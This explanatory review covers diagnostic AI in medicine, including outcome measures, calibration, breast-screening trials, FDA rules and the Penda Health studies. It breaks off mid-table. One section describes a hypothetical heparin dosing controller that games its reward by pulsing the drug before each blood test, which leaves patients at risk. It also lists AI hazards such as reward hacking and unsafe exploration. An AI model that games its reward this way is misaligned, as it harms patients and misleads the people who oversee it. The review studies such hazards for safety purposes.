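# Diagnostic AI in medicine: how misspecified outcome measures and clinician interfaces cause harm, and how safety is assured

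## What a diagnostic system predicts, what it is scored on and what the clinician sees

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Older systems follow rules that medical experts wrote, such as a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. More recent research has concentrated on machine learning, in which an algorithm searches the records of many past patients for patterns that go with each diagnosis. Machine learning systems read chest X-rays, classify photographs of skin lesions, detect irregular heart rhythms and predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

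By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the 691 cleared up to July 2023, 77% of which were for radiology. Nearly all of the 691 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new product.

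A diagnostic system shows a clinician a number or a mark on a screen, and any benefit or harm to the patient comes through what the clinician does next. Developers train and test the system on something they can count, which is seldom the patient's recovery.

### From the record to the recovery

A woman awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour needs an advanced operation if the tumour is malignant, but a more conservative one is enough if it is benign. The ADNEX model estimates the probability of malignancy before surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example, with the records of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

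Staff first measure things about her and record them, with some error. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration* that two examiners can grade the blood supply of the same tumour differently, and that blood markers vary with the test kit. The developers assume that these measurements mean the same at her hospital as at the hospitals that supplied the training records, but this assumption can fail badly. In *Safety challenges of AI in medicine*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite a model for retinal images whose error rate rose from 5.5% on its training data to 46.6% on images from another vendor.

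The target is the quantity that developers train the system to predict, here malignancy. The label is the recorded value of that target for each past patient. For an ovarian tumour, the label can be based on tissue that the surgeon removed, which is about as reliable as medical labels get. Labels for pneumonia are less reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives pneumonia as an example of a poorly defined outcome that experts assign inconsistently. Developers have only the recorded label, and they assume that it matches the disease.

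Developers then fit the model to the labels and report a score on patients whose data were not used to fit it. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. But the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for the advanced operation.

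Someone has to choose a threshold, the risk score above which the system alerts or recommends action, to turn a probability into advice. For ADNEX the common choice is 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range anywhere from 5% to 40%. At 10%, the model classed 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It classed the other 316 as low risk, of whom 20 had cancer. These counts are measured, but whether 10% is the right threshold for a particular woman is a matter of judgement.

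The counts come from comparing the model's output with the labels, before any surgeon sees the result, so they would be the same whether the hospital displayed it as a percentage, a red banner or a line at the bottom of a report. Going beyond the counts means assuming that the surgeon reads the display as its designers meant it, weighs it against what else she knows, and overrules it when it is wrong. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that people generally take this last step for granted, even though automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, makes it less likely.

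The treatment comes next, followed by the patient outcome, which may be recovery, a complication or death. A correct prediction does not help the patient if the surgeon had already planned the right operation. A 2026 review of joint replacement, *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, lists ways a prediction can improve care, such as changing a decision, saving time or preventing an error, but a model may do none of these.

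Public evidence also becomes scarcer as measures get closer to patient outcomes. In the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read, 24% of devices had a figure for sensitivity, 6.2% had one for positive predictive value (both defined below), and only three of the 691 had data on patient outcomes. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the devices are scanners for which a positive predictive value would make little sense, and manufacturers may hold data that the public summaries leave out.

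### The basic measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Calibration is how closely the risk that the system displays matches the share of patients given that risk who have the disease. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them have the disease.

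The counts below are invented. The same system uses the same threshold in a specialist clinic, where one patient in five has the disease, and in a screening programme, where one person in a hundred does. It displays a 69% risk for every patient it flags, because that figure was correct in the clinic.

| | Specialist clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
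| Flagged, disease present | 180 | 9 |
| Flagged, disease absent | 80 | 99 |
| Not flagged, disease present | 20 | 1 |
| Not flagged, disease absent | 720 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 180 / 200 = 90% | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Specificity | 720 / 800 = 90% | 891 / 990 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 180 / 260 = 69% | 9 / 108 = 8% |
| Risk displayed for a flagged patient | 69% | 69% |

In the clinic most alarms are true. In the screening programme 99 of the 108 alarms are false, and nothing about the software has changed. Healthy people are so numerous there that one in ten of them far outnumbers nine in ten of the sick. The general formula is:

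positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. If sensitivity stayed at 90%, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1% for half the alarms in the screening programme to be true.

The table also favors the system, because it uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups. Challen and colleagues doubted that these would stay the same for one skin cancer model, because its developers had trained it on lesions that doctors had already thought worth a biopsy, and lesions in the general population look different.

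Consumer devices raise the rare-disease problem on a large scale. Apple obtained FDA authorisation for software that uses its watch to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Many wearers are young and at low risk. Challen reported preliminary results from a large study in which follow-up monitoring with an electrocardiogram patch confirmed only 34% of the alerts. He thought it too early to draw conclusions. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so an unconfirmed alert was not necessarily false.

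Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is 90% in both columns, so it does not show the difference between the two settings. A program that flagged nobody would score 99% in the screening programme, higher than the real system, while finding no disease. The 2026 cardiology guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes this problem for rare conditions generally.

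The last row of the table shows a failure of calibration. A doctor in the screening programme sees 69% on the screen when the true figure for flagged patients is 8%. Real models are also miscalibrated, though less severely. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a comparison, on two million British patients, of two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206 because it overestimated risk. Anyone choosing by AUROC would still have picked NICE Framingham.

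ADNEX erred in the opposite direction. The 894 women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. When the 2024 team corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose, specificity fell, and overall accuracy got worse. This is expected at a threshold as low as 10%. Raising the estimates puts more women above the threshold, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. A developer who chose the version with the higher accuracy would have kept the wrong probabilities and missed more cancers.

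### Misspecified targets and interfaces

A target, measure or interface is misspecified if it can be satisfied while the patient is worse off. Accuracy was a misspecified measure in the ovarian example.

Stroke software shows how clinicians may misunderstand an interface. Some strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, and these need urgent treatment. Several companies sell software that flags suspected blockages on brain scans so that a specialist reads those scans sooner. The software does not diagnose, and every scan stays in the queue. The FDA explained this to health care providers in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022), because information from real-world use suggested that some of them might not know it. A scan without a flag may still show a blocked artery, and some products do not examine every artery in the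 brain.

A missing flag looks the same whether the arteries are clear, the software missed a blockage, or the blockage is in an artery the software never examines. A hurried doctor can easily take all three for "clear", so a patient may go untreated even when the software flags what its makers designed it to flag. In its letter, the FDA described a potential for misdiagnosis, injury or death but gave no count of cases, so the letter establishes that the misreading is a real concern but not how often it harms patients.

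The standard illustration of a misspecified target involves heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much of it causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so hospital staff test the patient's blood every few hours and adjust the dose. The test, called aPTT (activated partial thromboplastin time), measures how many seconds the blood takes to clot. Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford (2016), in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*, built a system to recommend doses, using the records of 4,470 intensive care patients. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the series of actions that earns the highest total of a numerical reward. The reward for each hour *t* was:

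r(t) = 2 / (1 + e^−(aPTT(t) − 60)) − 2 / (1 + e^−(aPTT(t) − 100)) − 1

This is almost 1 when the clotting time is between 60 and 100 seconds and drops quickly towards −1 outside that range. For hours without a measurement, the team carried the last value forward.

Among patients held back for testing, the reward was highest where the doctors' actual doses had been closest to the system's recommendations. This result is based on clotting times in old records and does not include counts of bleeds or clots. The system did not dose any patients, and its design let clinicians approve or overrule every recommendation.

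Challen and colleagues imagined a more autonomous successor to the system in this study, one that controls the drip itself and continues to learn. Such a controller might learn to give a pulse of heparin immediately before each blood test. The result would be in range and earn a high reward, but the patient would never have the stable control that the doctors wanted, and could spend the hours between tests at risk of a clot. The algorithm would repeat the pulses because they had earned reward, without any intention to cheat.

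The controller's designers would have wanted steady clotting but rewarded the clotting time at the moment somebody draws blood, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Wang and colleagues call the fault in the objective "objective mis-specification" and the shortcut that an algorithm finds through it "reward hacking". Testing the blood more often would narrow the gap between the proxy and steady clotting, but Challen and colleagues also worried about a controller whose dosing strategies require inconveniently frequent and expensive tests.

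### The hazards that Challen and colleagues listed

The heparin controller is an example from a framework that Challen and colleagues wrote partly for hospital clinical safety staff, who look for hazards (situations that could lead to patient harm) so that someone can control them in advance. Challen and colleagues took much of their vocabulary from AI safety research, particularly *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and gave a medical example of each term.

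They sorted the hazards by when they expected them to matter. In the short term, they listed distribution shift (patients or conditions that differ from the training data), failure to account for how serious an error is, predictions that nobody can inspect, and systems that give an answer when they should decline to. In the medium term, they listed clinicians' complacency, the reinforcement of outdated practice, and self-fulfilling predictions, as when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold the treatment that might have proved it wrong.

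A 2019 paper listed four long-term hazards: harmful side effects of a narrowly defined goal, reward hacking, dangerous experiments by a system that is still learning, and a need for supervision that is too laborious to provide. The paper called them "merely theoretical" in medicine but noted that researchers had already observed them in test environments for machine learning.

That ordering follows the expected arrival of autonomous systems that keep learning, and it is reasonable for reward hacking in the strict sense. But the weakness that reward hacking exploits can appear much earlier. A system trained once on a poor proxy and then frozen can still score well while patients do badly, although it cannot learn new ways of doing so after the hospital installs it.

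### Three views of what makes a system safe enough

Clinicians, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of the path from data to patient outcome needs evidence before a hospital uses a system. Some hold that an accurate system is safe enough if a qualified clinician reviews its output and makes the final decision. Others hold that accuracy, even with supervision, does not justify using a system until a trial or a comparable study shows that patients fare better with it. A third group asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They want developers and hospitals to identify the hazards across the whole pathway and show how they control each one.

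## The case for deploying accurate systems under a clinician's supervision

Supporters of deploying accurate systems under a clinician's supervision compare them with current hospital diagnosis, which also makes errors. Their best evidence comes from breast screening, because screening programmes count the cancers they miss. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but the programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

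Many of the others surface as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screen and the next one. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms from 119 such cases in Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in 37. Hindsight makes signs easier to see, but some of those women could probably have started treatment sooner.

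Specialists are also scarce. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, describe a lack of breast radiologists in Norway and across Europe. Double reading adds to the strain: as Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out, it doubles the labour on a task where the vast majority of examinations turn out negative. Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist, puts the growth in imaging at about 8% a year in NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*

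Advocates of deployment argue that waiting for more evidence also harms patients. A woman whose breast cancer is small when doctors find it has a very good chance of recovery, and that chance falls if they find it later. A trial that follows patients to recovery or death takes years, and meanwhile radiologists keep missing cancers that software might have marked.

The last part of the argument is that a qualified person makes the decision, can overrule the software's advice and is responsible for the result. Doctors already use blood tests and scanners on these terms, knowing that both are sometimes wrong. The system can therefore make some mistakes, as long as it is accurate enough that clinicians using it do at least as well as clinicians did before.

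### The MASAI trial

A team led by Kristina Lång at Lund University tested that claim in the Swedish screening programme with a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, so a radiologist still read every mammogram. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, ten examinations take about 11 readings instead of the previous 20, a saving of 45%, close to the 44% the trial measured.

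*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the results, which the researchers published in stages. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

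Detecting more cancers does not necessarily make screening better, as radiologists had already learned from older computer-aided mammography. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, which needed two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive, so a screening method that let more of them through would do harm even if it found more cancers overall. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds the final detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

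| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All cancers diagnosed, per 1,000 women (sum) | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the first row divided by the third, apart from rounding. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031) and held across age groups and levels of breast density.

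### What the 20% margin allowed

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial that tested whether women would be much worse off if radiologists did far less reading. In such a trial, the designers set a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept in exchange for the new method's other advantages. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The new method passes if the whole interval stays within the margin.

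The margin was 20% and the control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the designers were prepared to tolerate a true rate of up to about 2.11. That would be 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Women and radiology managers might reasonably disagree about whether a 44% saving in work is worth that increase, because it is a value judgement.

The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Given the control rate, the true effect of AI-supported reading could plausibly be anything from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to about 0.3 more. The new method passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was just under the limit of 1.20. If the observed rates had been identical, an interval of the same relative width would have run from about 0.74 to 1.35, and the trial would have failed. With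 so few interval cancers, the AI group needed an observed rate roughly 10% lower than the control group's to pass.

Many reports made a stronger claim. Allegretto's news story, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, says AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers by 12%, and the headline of The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* makes the same claim without the number. The 12% comes from the ratio of 0.88, or 82 interval cancers against 93. It correctly describes what happened to the women in the trial, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents it that way, but the claim that AI reduces interval cancers goes beyond the data. The confidence interval includes 1, the value for no effect, and the P value was 0.41, so if AI made no difference, chance alone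 would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten. The European panel called the reduction nonsignificant.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues presented these differences only descriptively. Lång went further in her comments to The ASCO Post, saying that AI-supported screening had led to fewer aggressive or advanced interval cancers.

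MASAI is still a solid result despite these limitations. Radiologists using AI did a little over half the usual reading and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The trial also ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than about 18%.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more per 1,000 overall. Random assignment should give the two groups nearly the same number of cancers. Unless chance accounts for much of the gap, most of the extra cancers found by screening would not have come to light within two years without AI.

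Some of the extra cancers found with AI are presumably slow-growing ones that radiologists would have found at a later screen, perhaps when treatment was harder. Others may be cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. She may have surgery and radiotherapy, and spend years as a cancer patient, without benefit. Detection rate and sensitivity are both misspecified because an overdiagnosed cancer still counts as a cancer found and so raises them.

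Researchers at Lund reply that the additional cancers were mostly small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and AI did not raise MASAI's sensitivity for in-situ cancers. The European panel took this pattern as a sign of genuine benefit. That is reasonable, though some invasive tumours also grow too slowly to matter, particularly in older women. Lång wants further studies of the same women in future screening rounds, which could help settle the question. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find later, and the control group should catch up. If the gap never closes, the extra cancers were largely overdiagnosed.

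Evidence from Germany is less reassuring. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites and found a detection rate 17.6% higher with AI. But detection of DCIS rose by 67.6%, while the 7.8% rise for invasive cancer could be due to chance. DCIS accounted for about 0.6 of the roughly one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women. Among invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found 30% more of the lowest grade and 29% fewer of the highest grade, which is nearly the opposite of what screening is meant to achieve. The study was not randomised, so differences between the women may explain part of these results.

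### Results outside Sweden

In the German study, known as PRAIM, the software and the radiologists each caught cancers that the other had missed. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged some mammograms as normal. When a radiologist called a mammogram clear that the software had rated highly suspicious, the viewer displayed an alert asking for a second look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

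That freedom of choice also makes the comparison harder to trust. The AI group contained more mammograms that the software considered normal (59.4% against 53.3%), so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted the results for this and for which radiologists had done the reading. The recall rate was higher with AI before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly lower afterwards (37.4 against 38.3). The adjustment held up in several checks, but a result that reverses after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. Vara, which makes the software, was among the researchers' employers.

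In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a more cautious Scottish study, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) kept the usual double reading for all 10,889 women and used AI as an extra check. The software flagged 1,345 mammograms that the human readers had not recalled. Radiologists reviewed these, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Seven were invasive, and three of the four cases of DCIS were high-grade, so overdiagnosis looks less likely here than in Germany, although 11 cases are very few. The reported workload saving of up to 31% comes from a simulation, which assumes that radiologists would read just as well under the new arrangement. The team does not yet have figures for interval cancers.

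Taken together, the studies show a smaller benefit than MASAI alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found practically no change in detection (a ratio of 1.01) or in recalls (1.00). These averages may understate what AI can do, because many studies use old mammograms. Nobody recalled women whom only the software had flagged, so researchers often cannot tell whether they had cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, is also cautious. It notes that a randomised trial has shown higher detection, but in one country with one AI system, and recommends that each programme test a system locally before relying on it.

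*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in England, supports that advice. It covers 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the old ones.

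Britain is now running the test that supporters of supervised deployment would want. In November 2026 EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast screening, began recruiting in Cambridge. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part at 30 sites over three years. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the trial aims to find out whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. NHS staff will make all the clinical decisions. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, told reporters that her team also wants to avoid overdiagnosing mild disease.

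The shortage of radiologists is leading researchers to study screening in which no clinician reads some of the mammograms. In a Spanish study that Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and nobody read the ones that the software rated low-risk. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that their German sites could also have left every mammogram tagged as normal unread and still found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. Such results may eventually justify automation, but the argument for supervised systems does not, because most of these women would have no supervising clinician. Jessie Gommers said that the MASAI results do not support replacing health professionals.

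### Independent review in US device law

American law builds the argument from supervision into the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of that definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, so its makers do not need the agency's permission to sell it. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

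1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

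Mammography software fails the first criterion even when a radiologist supervises it closely, so it stays regulated despite having some of the best trial evidence. A program that suggests treatments from a patient's notes may be exempt from regulation without any trial.

The fourth criterion, that clinicians can check the software's reasoning, is the most important. In its current guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, and the FDA notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

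The FDA issued looser guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 6 January version with the 2022 guidance. Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Because this is a choice about enforcement, the agency can reverse it without a change in the law.

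One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Its maker can now sell it without FDA review. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is still regulated as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance is unclear about predictions that fall between these two cases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

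In the revision, the FDA also asks for less detailed disclosure. A summary of the general method, written at a level that suits the user, can be enough, and the FDA wants makers to put the most relevant information first. This should make the material easier to read in a busy clinic, and it protects trade secrets, but it may also give clinicians less information for checking a recommendation.

The FDA does not itself verify the accuracy of exempt software, although the case for supervision depends on that accuracy. It recommends that the maker describe its validation results, which leaves the clinician to judge the evidence as well as the advice. The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and what the software shows, so a maker can meet it without proving that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, although the FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests.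 Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that has not been properly validated can harm patients.

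## The case for judging systems by what happens to patients

Critics of relying on accuracy and supervision agree that a system must be accurate, but doubt that accuracy predicts how much patients benefit. A correct alert helps only if it changes the clinician's plan and the new treatment works. Each step fails for some patients, so a large gain in accuracy can produce little or no gain in health. False alarms, extra tests and longer visits can cancel any gain that remains.

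The same doubt applies to process measures, which record what clinicians did or wrote, such as whether the notes contain an appropriate diagnosis. These measures reflect patient care more directly than an AUROC does, but a clinic can improve its notes without making anyone healthier. The opponents therefore want evidence of what happens to patients.

### Computer-aided mammography

Much of the support for this argument comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising reader studies, in which radiologists read a fixed set of old mammograms with and without the software. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for CAD by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

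In the 2003 study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom later turned out to have interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings instead of 16.9%. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case. About a quarter of the women in the study had cancer, while ordinary screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. At the same rate of marking, a radiologist in a screening programme would have to look at more than 500 marks for each cancer.

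Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led a 2007 study of CAD in routine use at 43 facilities in three US states. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports an AUROC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. At the facilities that adopted the software, the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. Fenton's team wrote that practices had adopted CAD quickly "despite tentative evidence of clinical benefits".

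Critics of the study noted that only seven of the 43 facilities had adopted CAD, some of them very recently, so their radiologists may still have been learning to use it. A group led by Gromet found that CAD helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. A 2008 randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

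*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) largely answered the objection about radiologists' inexperience with CAD. It compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. All were taken after 2003, when radiologists should have known the software well, according to HealthDay's *Computer aided mammograms may not be worth the cost* (2015). Sensitivity, specificity and the detection of invasive cancer were no better with CAD. Radiologists using it found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which carries a risk of overdiagnosis, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*.

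By then CAD was adding $400 million a year to the cost of American mammography, one of the researchers wrote in *Computer aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute). In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton (2015) called for Medicare to stop paying for it.

The two large studies were not randomised and did not count deaths. They show that a benefit measured on test sets can vanish in ordinary practice, and that 17 years can pass between a system's approval and a convincing answer on whether it helps. The best evidence on whether improving clinicians' everyday work also helps their patients comes from Kenya.

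### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for about three years and are not doctors. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, which sends the officer's typed notes to GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) made by OpenAI. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to reply to instructions. AI Consult shows advice with a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem the model detects, and the officer decides what to do.

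Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from this rollout. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and scored each part of the care from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 meaning a clinically meaningful error. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

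The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes differences between groups harder to detect, so it does not explain the result. OpenAI's role also calls for caution, because it paid for the study, selected the physicians and employed several of the authors.

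Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's own models grade notes. The models' grades showed treatment errors falling by 21.5% and 19.1%, more than the physicians' grades had shown. The researchers suggested that this might be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. An LLM had been judging the notes while the officers wrote them, so the officers may have learned to write notes that LLMs rate highly.

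When Penda's staff telephoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Red alerts did not work well at first. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red signal still in place, including in the group without access, where the software ran invisibly. The rate began at 35–40% in both groups, so officers who could see the warnings were often missing or ignoring them. Managers then coached the officers and sent each one their own rate and their ranking among colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterward.

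The share of visits left in red can also be misused, because an officer can clear an alert by changing the notes. It still provides some information about care, since physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green one.

### The trial that counted treatment failures

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of its authors began a randomised trial in the same network. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

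The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as failures, without knowing which officers had used the tool.

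The results below are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is the odds with AI Consult divided by the odds without it. A value above 1 means the event was more common with AI Consult, after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers.

| | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
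| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
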